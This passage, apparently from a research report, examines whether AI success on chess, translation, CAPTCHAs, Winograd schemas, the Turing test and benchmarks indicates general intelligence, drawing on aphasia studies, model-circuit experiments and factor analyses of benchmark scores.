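By 2020 language models such as GPT-3 had learned to translate as a by-product of predicting text. Such models can also summarise documents, answer questions and write programs. Their training text covers toy boxes, playpens and fountain pens, so they acquire something like the encyclopedia that Bar-Hillel thought impossible. A current model will interpret "pen" as a playpen in his sentence "The box was in the pen", but this alone is weak evidence of such knowledge, since people have been quoting the sentence and explaining the answer for over sixty years. It also does not show whether a machine can translate every sentence that an expert could, including those whose translation depends on which cousin signed the papers.

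### CAPTCHAs

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle, such as a distorted word to type, that a website uses to keep out automated programs. The name stands for "completely automated public Turing test to tell computers and humans apart". Luis von Ahn and colleagues, who set out the theory in 2003, said that a program that passed would have solved a hard problem in AI, so either websites would have a working test or researchers would have made progress. This was a weaker claim than Hofstadter's or Bar-Hillel's, because it didn't say that only a generally intelligent machine could read the letters.

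The progress researchers made was in recognising images. In 2014 Google reported that a neural network it had developed to read house numbers in Street View photographs could also solve the hardest distorted-text puzzles in its CAPTCHA service with 99.8% accuracy. Reading house numbers and reading distorted words are similar tasks, and the network couldn't have explained what any of the words meant.

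### Winograd schemas

Hector Levesque, a computer scientist, proposed Winograd schemas in 2010 as a better test of understanding than the Turing test. A schema is a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two, and the difference changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large," the word "it" refers to the trophy. Replacing "large" with "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase. People resolve the pronoun without noticing any ambiguity, apparently because they know how objects fit into containers.

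Pairing the sentences keeps simple tricks from working. A program that always chose the noun nearest the pronoun would get one sentence of each pair right and the other wrong, so it would score 50%, the same as guessing. Levesque also excluded pairs that a program could settle by word association. One unsuitable sentence describes a racing car that zooms past a school bus because "it" was going so fast. A program could match "it" to the racing car just because racing cars and "fast" often appear together in text.

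Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who developed the test with Levesque, helped write the 2022 retrospective. They recall that they had expected a system that solved the schemas to have a reasonable amount of common sense and to be able to act intelligently in the broad way Turing had described.

At the test's only competition, in 2016, six programs answered 60 similar questions about pronouns in published texts. The best scored 58%. Most of the other programs relied on hand-written knowledge that covered only the published examples, and did no better than chance on new ones. Scores then rose fast. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first above-chance result on the original 285 sentences, a score of 57.1%, to 2018. In May 2019 Vid Kocijan and his collaborators reached 72.5% on a standard subset of 273 sentences. By November another group had reached 90.1%,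 compared with about 95% for people.

The system that reached 90.1% was a language model that its developers had trained further on WinoGrande, a collection of about 44,000 pronoun questions written by paid online workers. Hofstadter, who had once expected chess to require general intelligence, predicted something like this in an email to Davis in February 2011. He warned that the challenge would lead to clever brute-force techniques for one narrow type of sentence and leave the problem of understanding untouched.

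Flaws in the test explain some of the success. Researchers found that simple word patterns were enough to solve 37 of the 273 sentences. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired. A program can choose the roof because people talk about repairing roofs much more often than trees. But a program that solved all 37 this way and guessed the rest would score only about 57%, so these sentences can't account for a score of 90%.

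Yanai Elazar and colleagues also corrected the scoring, the training data and the form of the task, and found that models' scores dropped significantly. One correction is to give credit only if a model gets both sentences of a pair right. A model that gets 90% of single sentences right may get as few as 80% of pairs right, while random guessing gets 25% of pairs right.

Kocijan and colleagues concluded that both expectations about the test had been false. The designers had assumed that a machine would need common sense to resolve pronouns because people seem to use it. Kocijan and colleagues also doubted that any test of many short instances of one simple task can measure common sense, because developers can train a model on similar instances. They suggested larger tasks, such as answering free-form questions about a long document, even though these are harder to grade.

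This account is convincing for the 2019 systems but less informative about later ones. Kocijan and colleagues accept that large language models would probably also solve schemas on subjects missing from the collection, and they note that Elazar's analysis didn't cover models without task-specific training. They wrote around the release of ChatGPT that there was little evidence of consistent common sense in language models, and current models are much more capable.

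### The Turing test

Turing proposed his imitation game in 1950 to find out whether a machine could equal the "intellectual capacities of a man". He thought the questions could cover almost any field of human activity. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that his forecast about five-minute conversations, which many people have treated as the pass mark, was a separate prediction about machines around the year 2000.

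*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) provides the best evidence on the test. A judge exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then had to say which was the person. The 284 participants, undergraduates and paid online volunteers, took turns as judge and as human contestant. Judges who can't tell the difference will choose the machine about half the time.

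Some models received only short instructions that gave some background information and told them to convince the judge they were human. Others were also given the persona of a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. For comparison, the researchers included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple hand-written rules. They later repeated the experiment with 15-minute conversations and a newer model, GPT-5.

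| Machine | Chosen as the human, 5 minutes | Chosen as the human, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, short instructions | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5, short instructions | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, short instructions | 21% | not tested |

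Judges decided that GPT-4.5, rather than the real person, was the human nearly three times out of four. They recognized ELIZA as a machine, so careless guessing alone doesn't explain the high scores of the models with a persona.

Few judges tested the model's intellect, however. In 61% of games they made small talk, such as about the other party's day or job, and in 50% they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When judges explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned style, such as a typing error, or how smoothly the conversation had gone. Verdicts were more accurate than usual when the judge had picked someone as human for not knowing something, so a model may have to appear less knowledgeable to pass.

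The scores also don't track general ability. The persona doubled GPT-4.5's score without changing its knowledge of chemistry. GPT-4o is far more capable than ELIZA but, with short instructions, scored no higher. The researchers chose the persona after trying five sets of instructions on seven models, so they supplied part of what made the models seem human. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Benjamin Bergen says the models can appear human but may be less able to figure out what that takes.

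Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs instructions of some kind, and that simple tricks can't be the whole explanation, because a machine has to seem more human than half of the real people it competes with. This is a fair defence of the models' conversational ability, but if judges rarely ask hard questions, a machine can win without being able to answer them. Jones and Bergen themselves suggest that the test measures humanlikeness rather than intelligence.

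Other versions of the test have given mixed results. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), a model passed in Finnish. Judges were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. With so few games, their true accuracy when they reached a verdict could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 67%. Speech was harder to imitate. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), judges took the best system for a human 37.8% of the time in English, compared with 86.7% for human speakers.

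None of these experiments shows whether a machine could pass the unrestricted test with expert judges, the version that Yampolskiy's reduction requires. Jones and Bergen propose that future studies use expert judges, reward them for correct verdicts and let conversations run for an hour or more.

### The cases compared

| Problem | Original claim | What succeeded | What else it could do |
|---|---|---|---|
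| Chess | A program that could beat everyone would have general intelligence (Hofstadter, 1979) | Deep Blue's fast search, 1997 | Nothing |
| Translation | High quality needs a universal encyclopedia, which no machine can have (Bar-Hillel, 1960) | Neural translation networks from about 2016, then language models | The translation networks did nothing else; language models do many other tasks |
| CAPTCHAs | A program that passes has solved a hard AI problem (von Ahn and colleagues, 2003) | Image-recognition networks, by 2014 | Read other text in images, such as house numbers |
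| Winograd schemas | A system that passes has common sense and can act intelligently (Levesque and colleagues, from 2010) | Language models with extra training, 2019 | Other language tasks, usually after further training |
| Turing test | A machine that passes equals a person's intellectual capacities (Turing, 1950) | Language models with a persona, in short tests with lay judges | Many other tasks, which the score doesn't measure |

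### Specialised methods and broad systems

A specialised method could master chess because everything a player needs to know is on the board or in the rules. A program can work out the consequences of a move without knowing anything about the rest of the world. Translation and Winograd schemas require that wider knowledge, because the next sentence may depend on the size of a toy box or the price of a college education.

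Results on Winograd schemas partly support the old claim about language. Programs with hand-written rules did badly, and so did neural networks that learned mainly from the sentence and its immediate context. Kocijan and colleagues report that systems based on large language models did noticeably better than both. The broad training that helped these systems interpret pronouns also helped them summarize, answer questions and translate. Bar-Hillel was therefore right that a machine would need wide knowledge to deal with sentences like his, even if he was wrong about whether a machine could acquire that knowledge.

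However, the systems of 2019 were broad only by comparison with Deep Blue. They resolved 90% of the pronouns in Winograd schemas correctly but couldn't do most office jobs. Breadth helped produce this skill, but a system could have the skill without being broad. Someone who sees a machine solve Winograd schemas can reasonably guess that it learned from a lot of text and will be good at other language tasks. That guess fails if the developers trained the machine heavily on pronoun questions, and even a correct guess is little evidence that it could manage a warehouse.

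Programming resembles chess because tests give clear results. It also resembles translation, since deciding what a program should do takes knowledge from outside the code. Today's coding agents run on language models that already have broad abilities, so the agents' success can't by itself show that programming requires such breadth.

### The first-step fallacy and the AI effect

Critics of AI have long warned against treating each success as a step towards general intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the first-step fallacy, a term he took from Bar-Hillel. The fallacy is to assume that research has been "inching along a continuum" that ends in AI, so any improvement counts as progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

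Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, lists this fallacy first of four. The second is to assume that what is hard for people must be hard for machines. Chess is harder for people than looking around a room, but programs played good chess long before robots could see well. The third is to name programs and tests after the abilities we hope they show. A program may use statistical shortcuts to score well on a "reading comprehension" test, and many people will still conclude that it can read. The fourth is to assume that intelligence resides entirely in the brain. Mitchell argues that human thought also depends on the body and emotions.

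The monkey comparison fits Deep Blue well, since faster chess search would never have led to translation. It fits language models less well, because their developers extended much the same method from simple text prediction to a wide range of tasks. Mitchell cites the description of GPT-3 as a "step toward general intelligence" as an example of the fallacy, but that description looks more defensible now than the similar one of Deep Blue. She also listed carrying on a conversation among the hardest challenges for machines. A few years later, judges in short chats picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked real people.

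Defenders of AI reply that people redefine intelligence whenever a machine succeeds, which is known as the AI effect. The historian Pamela McCorduck called it an "odd paradox" that successful AI gets absorbed into other fields, leaving AI researchers with the problems they haven't solved. A well-known saying attributed to the computer scientist Larry Tesler defines AI as whatever hasn't been done yet. Shapiro's example, the calculus program SAINT, fits this pattern.

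We can distinguish unfair redefinition from honest correction by looking at what people predicted before the machine succeeded. Hofstadter wrote in 1979 that an unbeatable chess program would do more than play chess. Deep Blue couldn't, so he was wrong without any change to the standard. The designers of the Winograd challenge had also stated their expectations, and they judged that their own test had failed. The Turing test is less clear-cut, because the view that it measures humanlikeness gained support from machines passing it. But philosophers had criticised the test for decades before that, and the judges' questions provide independent evidence.

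The AI effect is a better objection to critics when they dismiss tasks one at a time. They may say that translation doesn't require general intelligence, then say the same of answering questions, writing programs and holding a conversation. Each statement may be true, since a different specialised machine could do each task. But a single model that does all of them is more general than any of those machines. If general intelligence is defined by performance, it consists of doing every such task, so the number and variety of tasks matter even if no single one is decisive.

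### What five famous cases can establish

Five cases are a small sample. Even if they had been picked at random from all the problems that people have called signs of general intelligence, and none of the five required it, as many as 45% of such problems might still require it. With that percentage, there would be about a 5% chance (0.55⁵) of picking five that didn't.

The cases are also a biased sample. Writers remember chess and the Turing test because someone made a bold claim and a machine's performance later made it look wrong. Several of the cases aren't independent either, because they depend on the same technology, neural networks trained on large amounts of data.

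The largest bias comes from looking only at problems that machines have solved. If a problem required general intelligence, no narrow machine could have solved it, so it would be missing from the table. The record can therefore show that people have been poor judges of which tasks are AI-complete, but it can't rule out that some tasks are.

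## Language and thought in people and in models

People are the only generally intelligent systems we know of, so it makes sense to check whether language and thinking can occur separately in them. The argument from fluent language to general ability would be weaker if some people spoke fluently but reasoned badly. There is better evidence on the opposite case, people who have lost language and can still think.

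### Thinking without language

Aphasia is a loss of language, usually after a stroke. People with global aphasia, the most severe form, can produce and understand only a few words. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews research on people with severe aphasia who can solve mathematical problems, reason logically, work out causes and understand what someone else believes. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) reports that some can also play chess.

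In *Agrammatic but numerate* (2005), Varley, Klessinger and colleagues tested three men with extensive damage to the left side of the brain. The men understood the words "lion", "man" and "hunted", but couldn't tell "The lion hunted the man" from "The man hunted the lion". They could tell 52 − 11 from 11 − 52, although the order matters there too.

In *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* (2021), Ivanova, Mineroff and colleagues tested two men with global aphasia, aged 68 and 70, using drawings of one person doing something to another. Some drawings were plausible, such as a police officer arresting a criminal, and others reversed the roles. The men did very badly at matching the drawings to sentences, but they judged which drawings were plausible almost as well as healthy people of their age. The test is demanding because many researchers consider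 working out who did what to whom a hallmark of language.

Other patients do worse. *Is There a Causal Link between the Left Lateralization of Language* reviews studies in which Baldo and coworkers gave stroke patients a card-sorting test and Raven's matrices, a set of visual puzzles. Patients with poorer language scored lower on these tests. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* reports that people with aphasia had more difficulty with puzzles that required relating several features than with those that only required completing a pattern. A general mental decline wouldn't explain that difference. Similarly, *Beyond language* reports that calculation suffered more than other number skills in one form of dementia that mainly affects language.

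Fedorenko and colleagues reply that the brain's language areas lie close to areas that support reasoning, so one injury often damages both. A correlation across patients also can't refute the evidence from individual cases. If arithmetic required grammar, Varley's three men couldn't have done it. But language may still help with harder problems, perhaps because people talk themselves through them.

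### What brain scans show

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen, which indicate where the brain is active. To find a person's language areas, researchers compare brain activity when the person reads sentences and when they read lists of made-up words. Fedorenko and colleagues report that these areas respond very little when the same person does arithmetic, solves logic problems, reads computer code or thinks about other people's beliefs.

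Arithmetic, logic and code mostly engage a different set of areas, the multiple demand network. Thinking about other people's beliefs engages a third set, the theory of mind network. A manager who understands a program and guesses why a customer is unhappy therefore uses largely separate parts of the brain for the two tasks. One person can be good at both, but the brain scans are not evidence that skill at code brings skill with customers.

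Ivanova and colleagues also scanned 24 healthy adults and analysed data from 21 of them. The participants saw drawings like those in the aphasia test, and sentences describing the same events. In some blocks they judged whether the event was plausible, and in others whether the drawing or sentence was moving left or right. Their language areas responded strongly when they judged the plausibility of the drawings, though less than for the sentences.

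This result is hard to reconcile with the claim by Fedorenko and colleagues that judgements about events leave the language areas largely inactive. The activity may occur because healthy people describe the drawings to themselves without being asked. The results from the two men with aphasia show that the task doesn't depend on this activity, which a scan alone could not have shown.

### Fluent language with impaired reasoning

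This evidence shows that people can think without language. Inferring general ability from fluent language depends on a different claim, that nobody can be fluent without being able to think. There is less evidence on that claim, and Fedorenko and colleagues give it one paragraph. They mention genetic conditions such as Down syndrome and Williams syndrome, in which people have intellectual disabilities but, they say, close to typical language. They add that schizophrenia can impair reasoning but spare language, and that some people with brain injuries struggle to solve problems while keeping full command of language.

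Down syndrome is a doubtful example. *Grammatical number inflection in Arabic-speaking children and young adults with Down syndrome* tested the form Arabic nouns take for exactly two of something. No age group produced the correct form more than 17% of the time, and the youngest group never produced it.

Semantic dementia, which destroys knowledge of the world, is a better case. Mahowald and colleagues describe patients who can still speak but struggle with facts such as the usual colour of a pumpkin, even when the test uses pictures. They also cite studies in which people with more damage to the multiple demand network did worse on tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

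People can still speak grammatically after a serious loss of knowledge or reasoning. But they probably couldn't write a sound legal opinion, so whether their language is intact depends on how much we count as language.

### Formal and functional competence

Mahowald and colleagues divide competence in language into two parts. Formal competence is the ability to get the form of a language right. It includes knowing that "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep" needs "are", even though the nearest noun is singular. Functional competence is the ability to use language to get things done in the world. It draws on abilities that aren't specific to language, such as logic, knowledge of facts, keeping track of a changing situation and understanding other people.

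"We run out of flour on Friday, so I'll order some on Saturday" is perfect English but a bad plan. Mahowald and colleagues call it a fallacy to assume that being good at language means being good at thought. They also reject the converse mistake of critics who conclude that a model is a poor model of language because it reasons poorly.

The argument from fluency fails on either meaning of "does language". Models clearly have formal competence, but that doesn't require general intelligence. Full functional competence may well require it, but a model's fluent prose doesn't show that the model has functional competence.

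Based on systems up to GPT-4, Mahowald and colleagues expected next-word prediction to teach language models formal competence but not, by itself, functional competence. They also suggested that a model that uses language as people do would need separate mechanisms for the two, which developers could build in or which might emerge during training. But they wrote that text contains so much human knowledge that a model trained only on text could in principle acquire much of functional competence.

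Developers later added reinforcement learning, chains of thought and external tools, which fits the first prediction. But capable models now get so much extra training that it is hard to tell how capable next-word prediction alone would have made them.

The gap between the two kinds of competence has also narrowed. Mahowald and colleagues had noted that GPT-3 was unreliable at adding three-digit numbers. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested six openly available models on 46 short tasks. Average accuracy was 85% on the language tasks and at least 81% on each of three kinds of reasoning. These figures somewhat overstate the models' ability, because the researchers kept only tasks that the models could do fairly reliably. They are also weak evidence of how well the models handle long pieces of work.

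### Looking for separate components

Researchers test the second prediction by switching off parts of a model and seeing which abilities suffer. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle did this with five models of 2 billion to 8 billion parameters in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025). For each of ten main tasks, they looked for a circuit, the smallest part of the network that can do the task almost as well as the whole network.

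One task was to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" instead of "is". The researchers ran the model on this phrase, but outside the circuit they substituted the activity that "The key on the cabinet" produces. If the model still chose "are", the circuit must contain most of what the task needs. They measured this with a score called faithfulness:

F = (m_C − m₀) / (m − m₀)

Here m is the whole model's performance, m_C is its performance when only the circuit receives the original phrase, and m₀ is its performance when every part receives the altered one. Suppose performance is the probability of "are" minus the probability of "is", and that m is 0.9, m₀ is −0.8 and m_C is 0.7. Then F = (0.7 + 0.8) / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 0.88. Hanna and colleagues required an F of at least 0.85.

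They found no single language region. Two circuits for formal tasks typically shared 15% of their combined connections, compared with 11% for a formal and a functional circuit. The division between formal and functional tasks was clearer when they ran one task's circuit on another task. Median faithfulness was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional ones, but only 0.01 to 0.05 between a formal task and a functional one. The division is real but weak, since even a circuit for a similar task recovered little of the performance.

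Han and colleagues found a much clearer division in larger models, with 24 billion to 123 billion adjustable numbers. They also compared pairs of slightly different problems, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They rated a neuron, one of the network's small computing units, as important if its activity changed between the two problems and the answer was sensitive to that change. Among the top 0.1% of neurons for each task, tasks of the same kind shared 12.9% on average, and tasks of different kinds shared 3.0%.

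They then disrupted the neurons important for one task by replacing their activity with that from the altered problem, and tested the model on all the other tasks.

| Neurons disrupted | Accuracy lost on other tasks of the same kind | Accuracy lost on tasks of other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic, code) | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
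| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

When Han and colleagues disrupted the language neurons, the models largely kept their ability to reason but made grammatical mistakes, rather like people with aphasia. When they disrupted the neurons for physical reasoning, the models reached wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences, a combination that is hard to document in people.

It isn't clear why the two studies differ. Hanna and colleagues also examined individual neurons and still found little overlap between formal tasks, so the difference more likely comes from model size, the choice of tasks or how each study selected neurons. Many of Han's tasks were close variants of one another, including nine kinds of arithmetic, which would raise the overlap within a group. Han and colleagues acknowledge that many of their tasks have never been tested on people in a brain scanner, so the match with human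 brain networks is partly an assumption.

Other work suggests that the boundaries are not always sharp. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) located and disrupted parts of 13 models, and argues that reasoning about other minds is integrated with pragmatic reasoning (working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words). *When Less Language is More* (2025) removed the part of a model's internal activity that marks its working language, and reports better reasoning across languages. But the models then increasingly answered in English, whatever the language of the question, so they still depended on language to some extent.

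Mahowald and colleagues were therefore partly right about separate mechanisms, which emerged in training without anyone designing them. Whether models need this separation to reason well is still unknown, because no study here compares equally trained models with and without it.

### From brains to machines

A language model's training text contains much more than grammar, and training can develop whatever abilities help to predict it. A model may therefore learn to reason as well as write fluently, even though the human brain's language areas can't do arithmetic.

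Han's results support this. GPT-2, an early model that did no better than chance on the reasoning tasks, separated language from everything else but had no distinct groups of neurons for different kinds of reasoning. The larger models had those groups and could do the tasks. The human evidence shows that fluency is not sufficient for thought in people, but not that a network trained on text can't learn to reason. The octopus argument still gives reason to doubt that such a network would cope with situations no text describes.

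The findings make fluency a weaker sign of other abilities in a model than in a person, since a developer can train a model to be fluent but weak at reasoning. The same training might improve two skills even if they use different neurons, so we also need training experiments and correlations between model scores.

### Language and the breadth of human thought

Some researchers think language does more than communicate thoughts. Watumull, in *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, replies to Fedorenko and colleagues that language creates thoughts, mainly for communicating with oneself. His arguments from aesthetics and linguistic theory don't explain how people with global aphasia can reason. The strongest claim, that there is no thought without language, still has defenders in philosophy but few in psychology, according to *Language may indeed influence thought*.

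A more modest view is that language lets people connect knowledge from different areas, and so makes their thinking general. Experiments with children that Fedorenko and colleagues cite give this some support. Children got better at comparing relations between objects after learning a word such as "same", or after someone called the bigger object "daddy" and the smaller one "baby". The studies of aphasia can't rule out such effects, because the patients had learned to think with the help of language long before they lost it. Science News' *Math minus Grammar* made this point about Varley's study, and *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) argues more generally that separate mechanisms in adults don't show that language and thought develop separately.

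Fedorenko and colleagues answer that language and reasoning already use separate brain areas in young children. They also point to deaf children who spend years with little or no language because they can't hear speech and nobody around them signs. These children can still learn mathematics and reason about causes, although some of their reasoning develops late. Language therefore seems helpful but not necessary for thinking to develop.

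The case for language is stronger for knowledge than for reasoning. General intelligence, as defined here, includes drafting patents and auditing banks, and nobody could learn either without reading or being told a great deal. Fedorenko and colleagues agree that language is a powerful way to pass on knowledge. A person without language might reason well and still be unable to do most of the jobs in a modern economy.

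This is a good reason to expect a model trained on text to be broad, because it learns from the same written record.

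## Whether skill at one task carries over to others

Language models that do well on one test usually do well on others, so skill at software may be some evidence of skill at management. But scores can also rise together because developers train models on many things at once. Training experiments can show whether learning one skill improves another.

### Extracting a general factor

A general factor is a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the correlation between scores on different tests. The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed one in 1904, after finding that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others.

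To look for one in language models, researchers start with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each test. They rescale every column so that its average is 0 and its standard deviation, the typical distance from the average, is 1. They then calculate the correlation between each pair of columns, which is 1 if the two tests agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. The simplest theory of these correlations is that each score has two parts:

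score on test i = λᵢ × g + a part specific to test i

Here g is the model's level on the general factor, and the loading λᵢ is the correlation between test i and that factor. If the specific parts are uncorrelated, the correlation between tests i and j is the product of their loadings, λᵢ × λⱼ.

Suppose scores in coding and mathematics correlate at 0.72, coding and law at 0.63, and mathematics and law at 0.56. A single factor with loadings of 0.9 for coding, 0.8 for mathematics and 0.7 for law reproduces all three correlations exactly. With only three tests, such a factor usually exists, so finding one proves little. Twelve tests have 66 correlations but only 12 loadings, so a single factor can fail to fit, and researchers measure how large the misfit is.

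### From one test to another

Even when there is a strong general factor, skill at one task can be an unreliable guide to skill at another. Suppose a coding test and a management test each correlate 0.8 with the factor. We should then expect them to correlate 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 with each other. Squaring that correlation gives the share of the variance, or spread, in one set of scores that the other explains, which is about 41%. Coding scores therefore do not explain the other 59% of the variance in management scores.

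If scores follow a bell curve, a model one standard deviation above average at coding has about an 80% chance of being above average at management. But a model two standard deviations above average at coding, roughly the top 2%, has only about a 17% chance of being that far above average at management. The best coder in a group of models will probably be a good manager by the group's standards, but probably not the best one.

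### One factor or several

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found a factor of about this strength. They used the scores of 591 models on 12 tests, taken from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The tests covered subjects such as school mathematics, history, medicine and common sense. All 66 correlations between pairs of tests were positive, with an average of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for mental tests in people. The average loading on the general factor was 0.81, and the factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% in people.

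The correlations are this strong partly because of the choice of tests. Nine of the 12 came from the same collection of multiple-choice questions, and none tested spatial reasoning. Many of the tests were also very long, which reduces random error and so raises correlations. The average correlation among the six shortest tests was 0.63, still higher than in people.

A strong general factor doesn't mean the models were capable. The average model solved only 18% of a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Ilić and Gignac treat general intelligence as a pattern of correlations, which can appear at any level of ability, whereas this report's definition depends on how much a system can do. They also leave open whether the models' scores reflect intelligence or merely what the models have learned.

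In an earlier study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues analysed 29 models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, and three factors, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, together explained 82% of the variance. The statistical fit was poor because there were so few models, and the factor names are approximate. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that the comprehension factor also covers tests of factual knowledge, common sense and deductive reasoning.

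Their results bear on the argument from predicting text, because skill at predicting text was a poor guide to skill at reasoning among these early models. The language-modelling factor, which consists mainly of scores for predicting the next token, correlated only 0.22 with the reasoning factor. Given the sample size, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from −0.14 to 0.53. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at prediction.

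The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the disagreement between such studies to their data. Psychologists spent decades assembling tests that cover most of human intelligence. Studies of language models rely on narrow sets of tests, and the population of models keeps changing, so a factor found in one year's models may not describe the next year's.

### What one dimension leaves out

Epoch AI has repeated the exercise with newer models and harder tests. Its Capabilities Index combines 39 benchmarks into one number for each model. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) reports that the weighted sum chosen to capture the most variance in benchmark scores captured about half of it. All the large weights in this sum were positive, including those for tests of science, competition mathematics and programming, so models that did well on one of these tests tended to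 do well on the others.

The analysts then looked for a pattern in the remaining half and found one that was barely distinguishable from noise. Models that scored high on it did well at operating computers and in simulated workplaces but badly at vision and advanced mathematics. The pattern was named "Claudiness" after a colleague noticed that the highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

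Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares each Claude model's general index with its separate indices for software and mathematics. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that a model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well at mathematics as a typical model with a general index of 160. In most Claude generations, the software index was higher than the general index and the mathematics index was lower, though for the two newest models, Opus 4.6 and 4.7, the mathematics index was within a point of the general one. The method forces all the indices to rise at the same overall pace, so it can't show whether mathematics has improved faster than software.

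Claudiness, a pattern in test scores, may offer some support for the idea that skill at coding carries over to management. Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, and its models also turned out unusually good at simulated office work. However, Anthropic may have trained them on office tasks as well, and coding tests were not among those with the largest weights in the pattern.

In a later analysis, Epoch AI sorted benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other subjects, and compared how they ranked AI models. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on a mathematics benchmark is therefore nearly as good a guide to its rank on a coding benchmark as to its rank on another mathematics benchmark.

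Yet none of these benchmarks measures success at running a real company over several years, so the correlations don't include the task we want to predict. A test on which every model scores zero wouldn't help either, because there would be no differences between models for a general factor to explain.

### Why scores rise together

Part of the correlation comes from comparing old models with new ones. Suppose skill at coding and skill at contracts are unrelated among models released in the same year. Suppose also that on each test, scores within a year have a standard deviation of 5 points and the average rises by 10 points each year. Across five years, the variance between years is 200 and the variance within a year is 25, so the two tests will correlate at 200 / 225, or about 0.89. A buyer could then use a coding score to estimate how new a model was, but not to choose among this year's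 models for contracts.

Epoch AI warns that its own correlations between benchmark scores are inflated because some of its benchmarks compare models released years apart. GPT-2, from 2019, does worse than a 2025 model on nearly every task, and that gap alone raises the correlations.

Even a correlation among models of the same age wouldn't show that one skill causes another. Epoch describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so whatever raises it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but developers pay for all of them because customers want them all. A company might have one team that collects medical questions, another that writes mathematics problems and a third that builds programming exercises. If every team does its job, each new model will be better at all three subjects,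 even if practice in one never helps with another.

Benchmark scores would look much the same in the deep and contingent worlds. In the deep world, a company could get a model that is good at management by training it to be excellent at programming, while in the contingent world it would have to train management skills separately. Epoch AI took Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because a developer that concentrated on coding did not also get exceptional mathematical ability. Epoch's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer*, published in August 2026, still treats the cause of the correlations between benchmark scores as an open question.

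### Adding code to pretraining

Experiments can test whether skill at one task carries over to others because researchers control what the model learns. Many early experiments tested whether training on computer code makes a model better at tasks unrelated to code. Developers had suspected this for years, but the models they compared also differed in many other ways.

In *To Code, or Not to Code?* (2025, first released in 2024), Aryabumi, Su and colleagues trained models from scratch on different mixtures of text and code. Their clearest comparison is between two models with 470 million parameters, each trained on 400 billion tokens. The first was trained only on text. The second was trained on 200 billion tokens of code, then on 200 billion tokens that were about 90% text. The second model scored 8.8% higher on 11 tests of reasoning in ordinary language, such as choosing the sensible end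 to a sentence. This is a relative gain, so a score of 50% would become 54.4%.

A third model was trained on equal amounts of code and text throughout. It was the best of these models at writing code, but its reasoning improved by only 3.2%. Further training on text raised such a model's score on factual questions by 22.2%, to 4.1% above that of the text-only model. Before that extra training, it must have scored below the text-only model, so code helped as long as it didn't displace too much text.

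Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, found more mixed results. They trained models of about 374 million parameters, repeating each condition with five random starting points. In one set of experiments, they kept the total amount of data at 132 billion tokens, so more code meant less text. In another, they kept the amount of text the same and added code, so poor performance could not be explained by a reduction in English text.

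More code improved performance on arithmetic and on tasks with a formal answer, such as turning "A hedgehog ate the cake" into a logical formula that states who ate and what was eaten. But it could harm performance on tasks that depend on grammar, word forms or knowledge of the world. It also raised scores on the tasks where the models were already doing best, and made scores vary more from task to task.

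So training on code can cause improvement on other tasks, which correlations alone could not show. But the gains were modest, and they were largest on tasks that, like code, have an exact structure. These models were also tiny by current standards and learned by predicting code, whereas today's coding agents get much of their skill from writing programs and testing whether they work.

### Reinforcement learning on mathematics

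That later kind of training is closer to what AI companies now rely on. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) started with Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model that had learned mainly to predict text. They trained it in two ways, only on mathematics problems, about 47,000 of them, and then tested it on other subjects.

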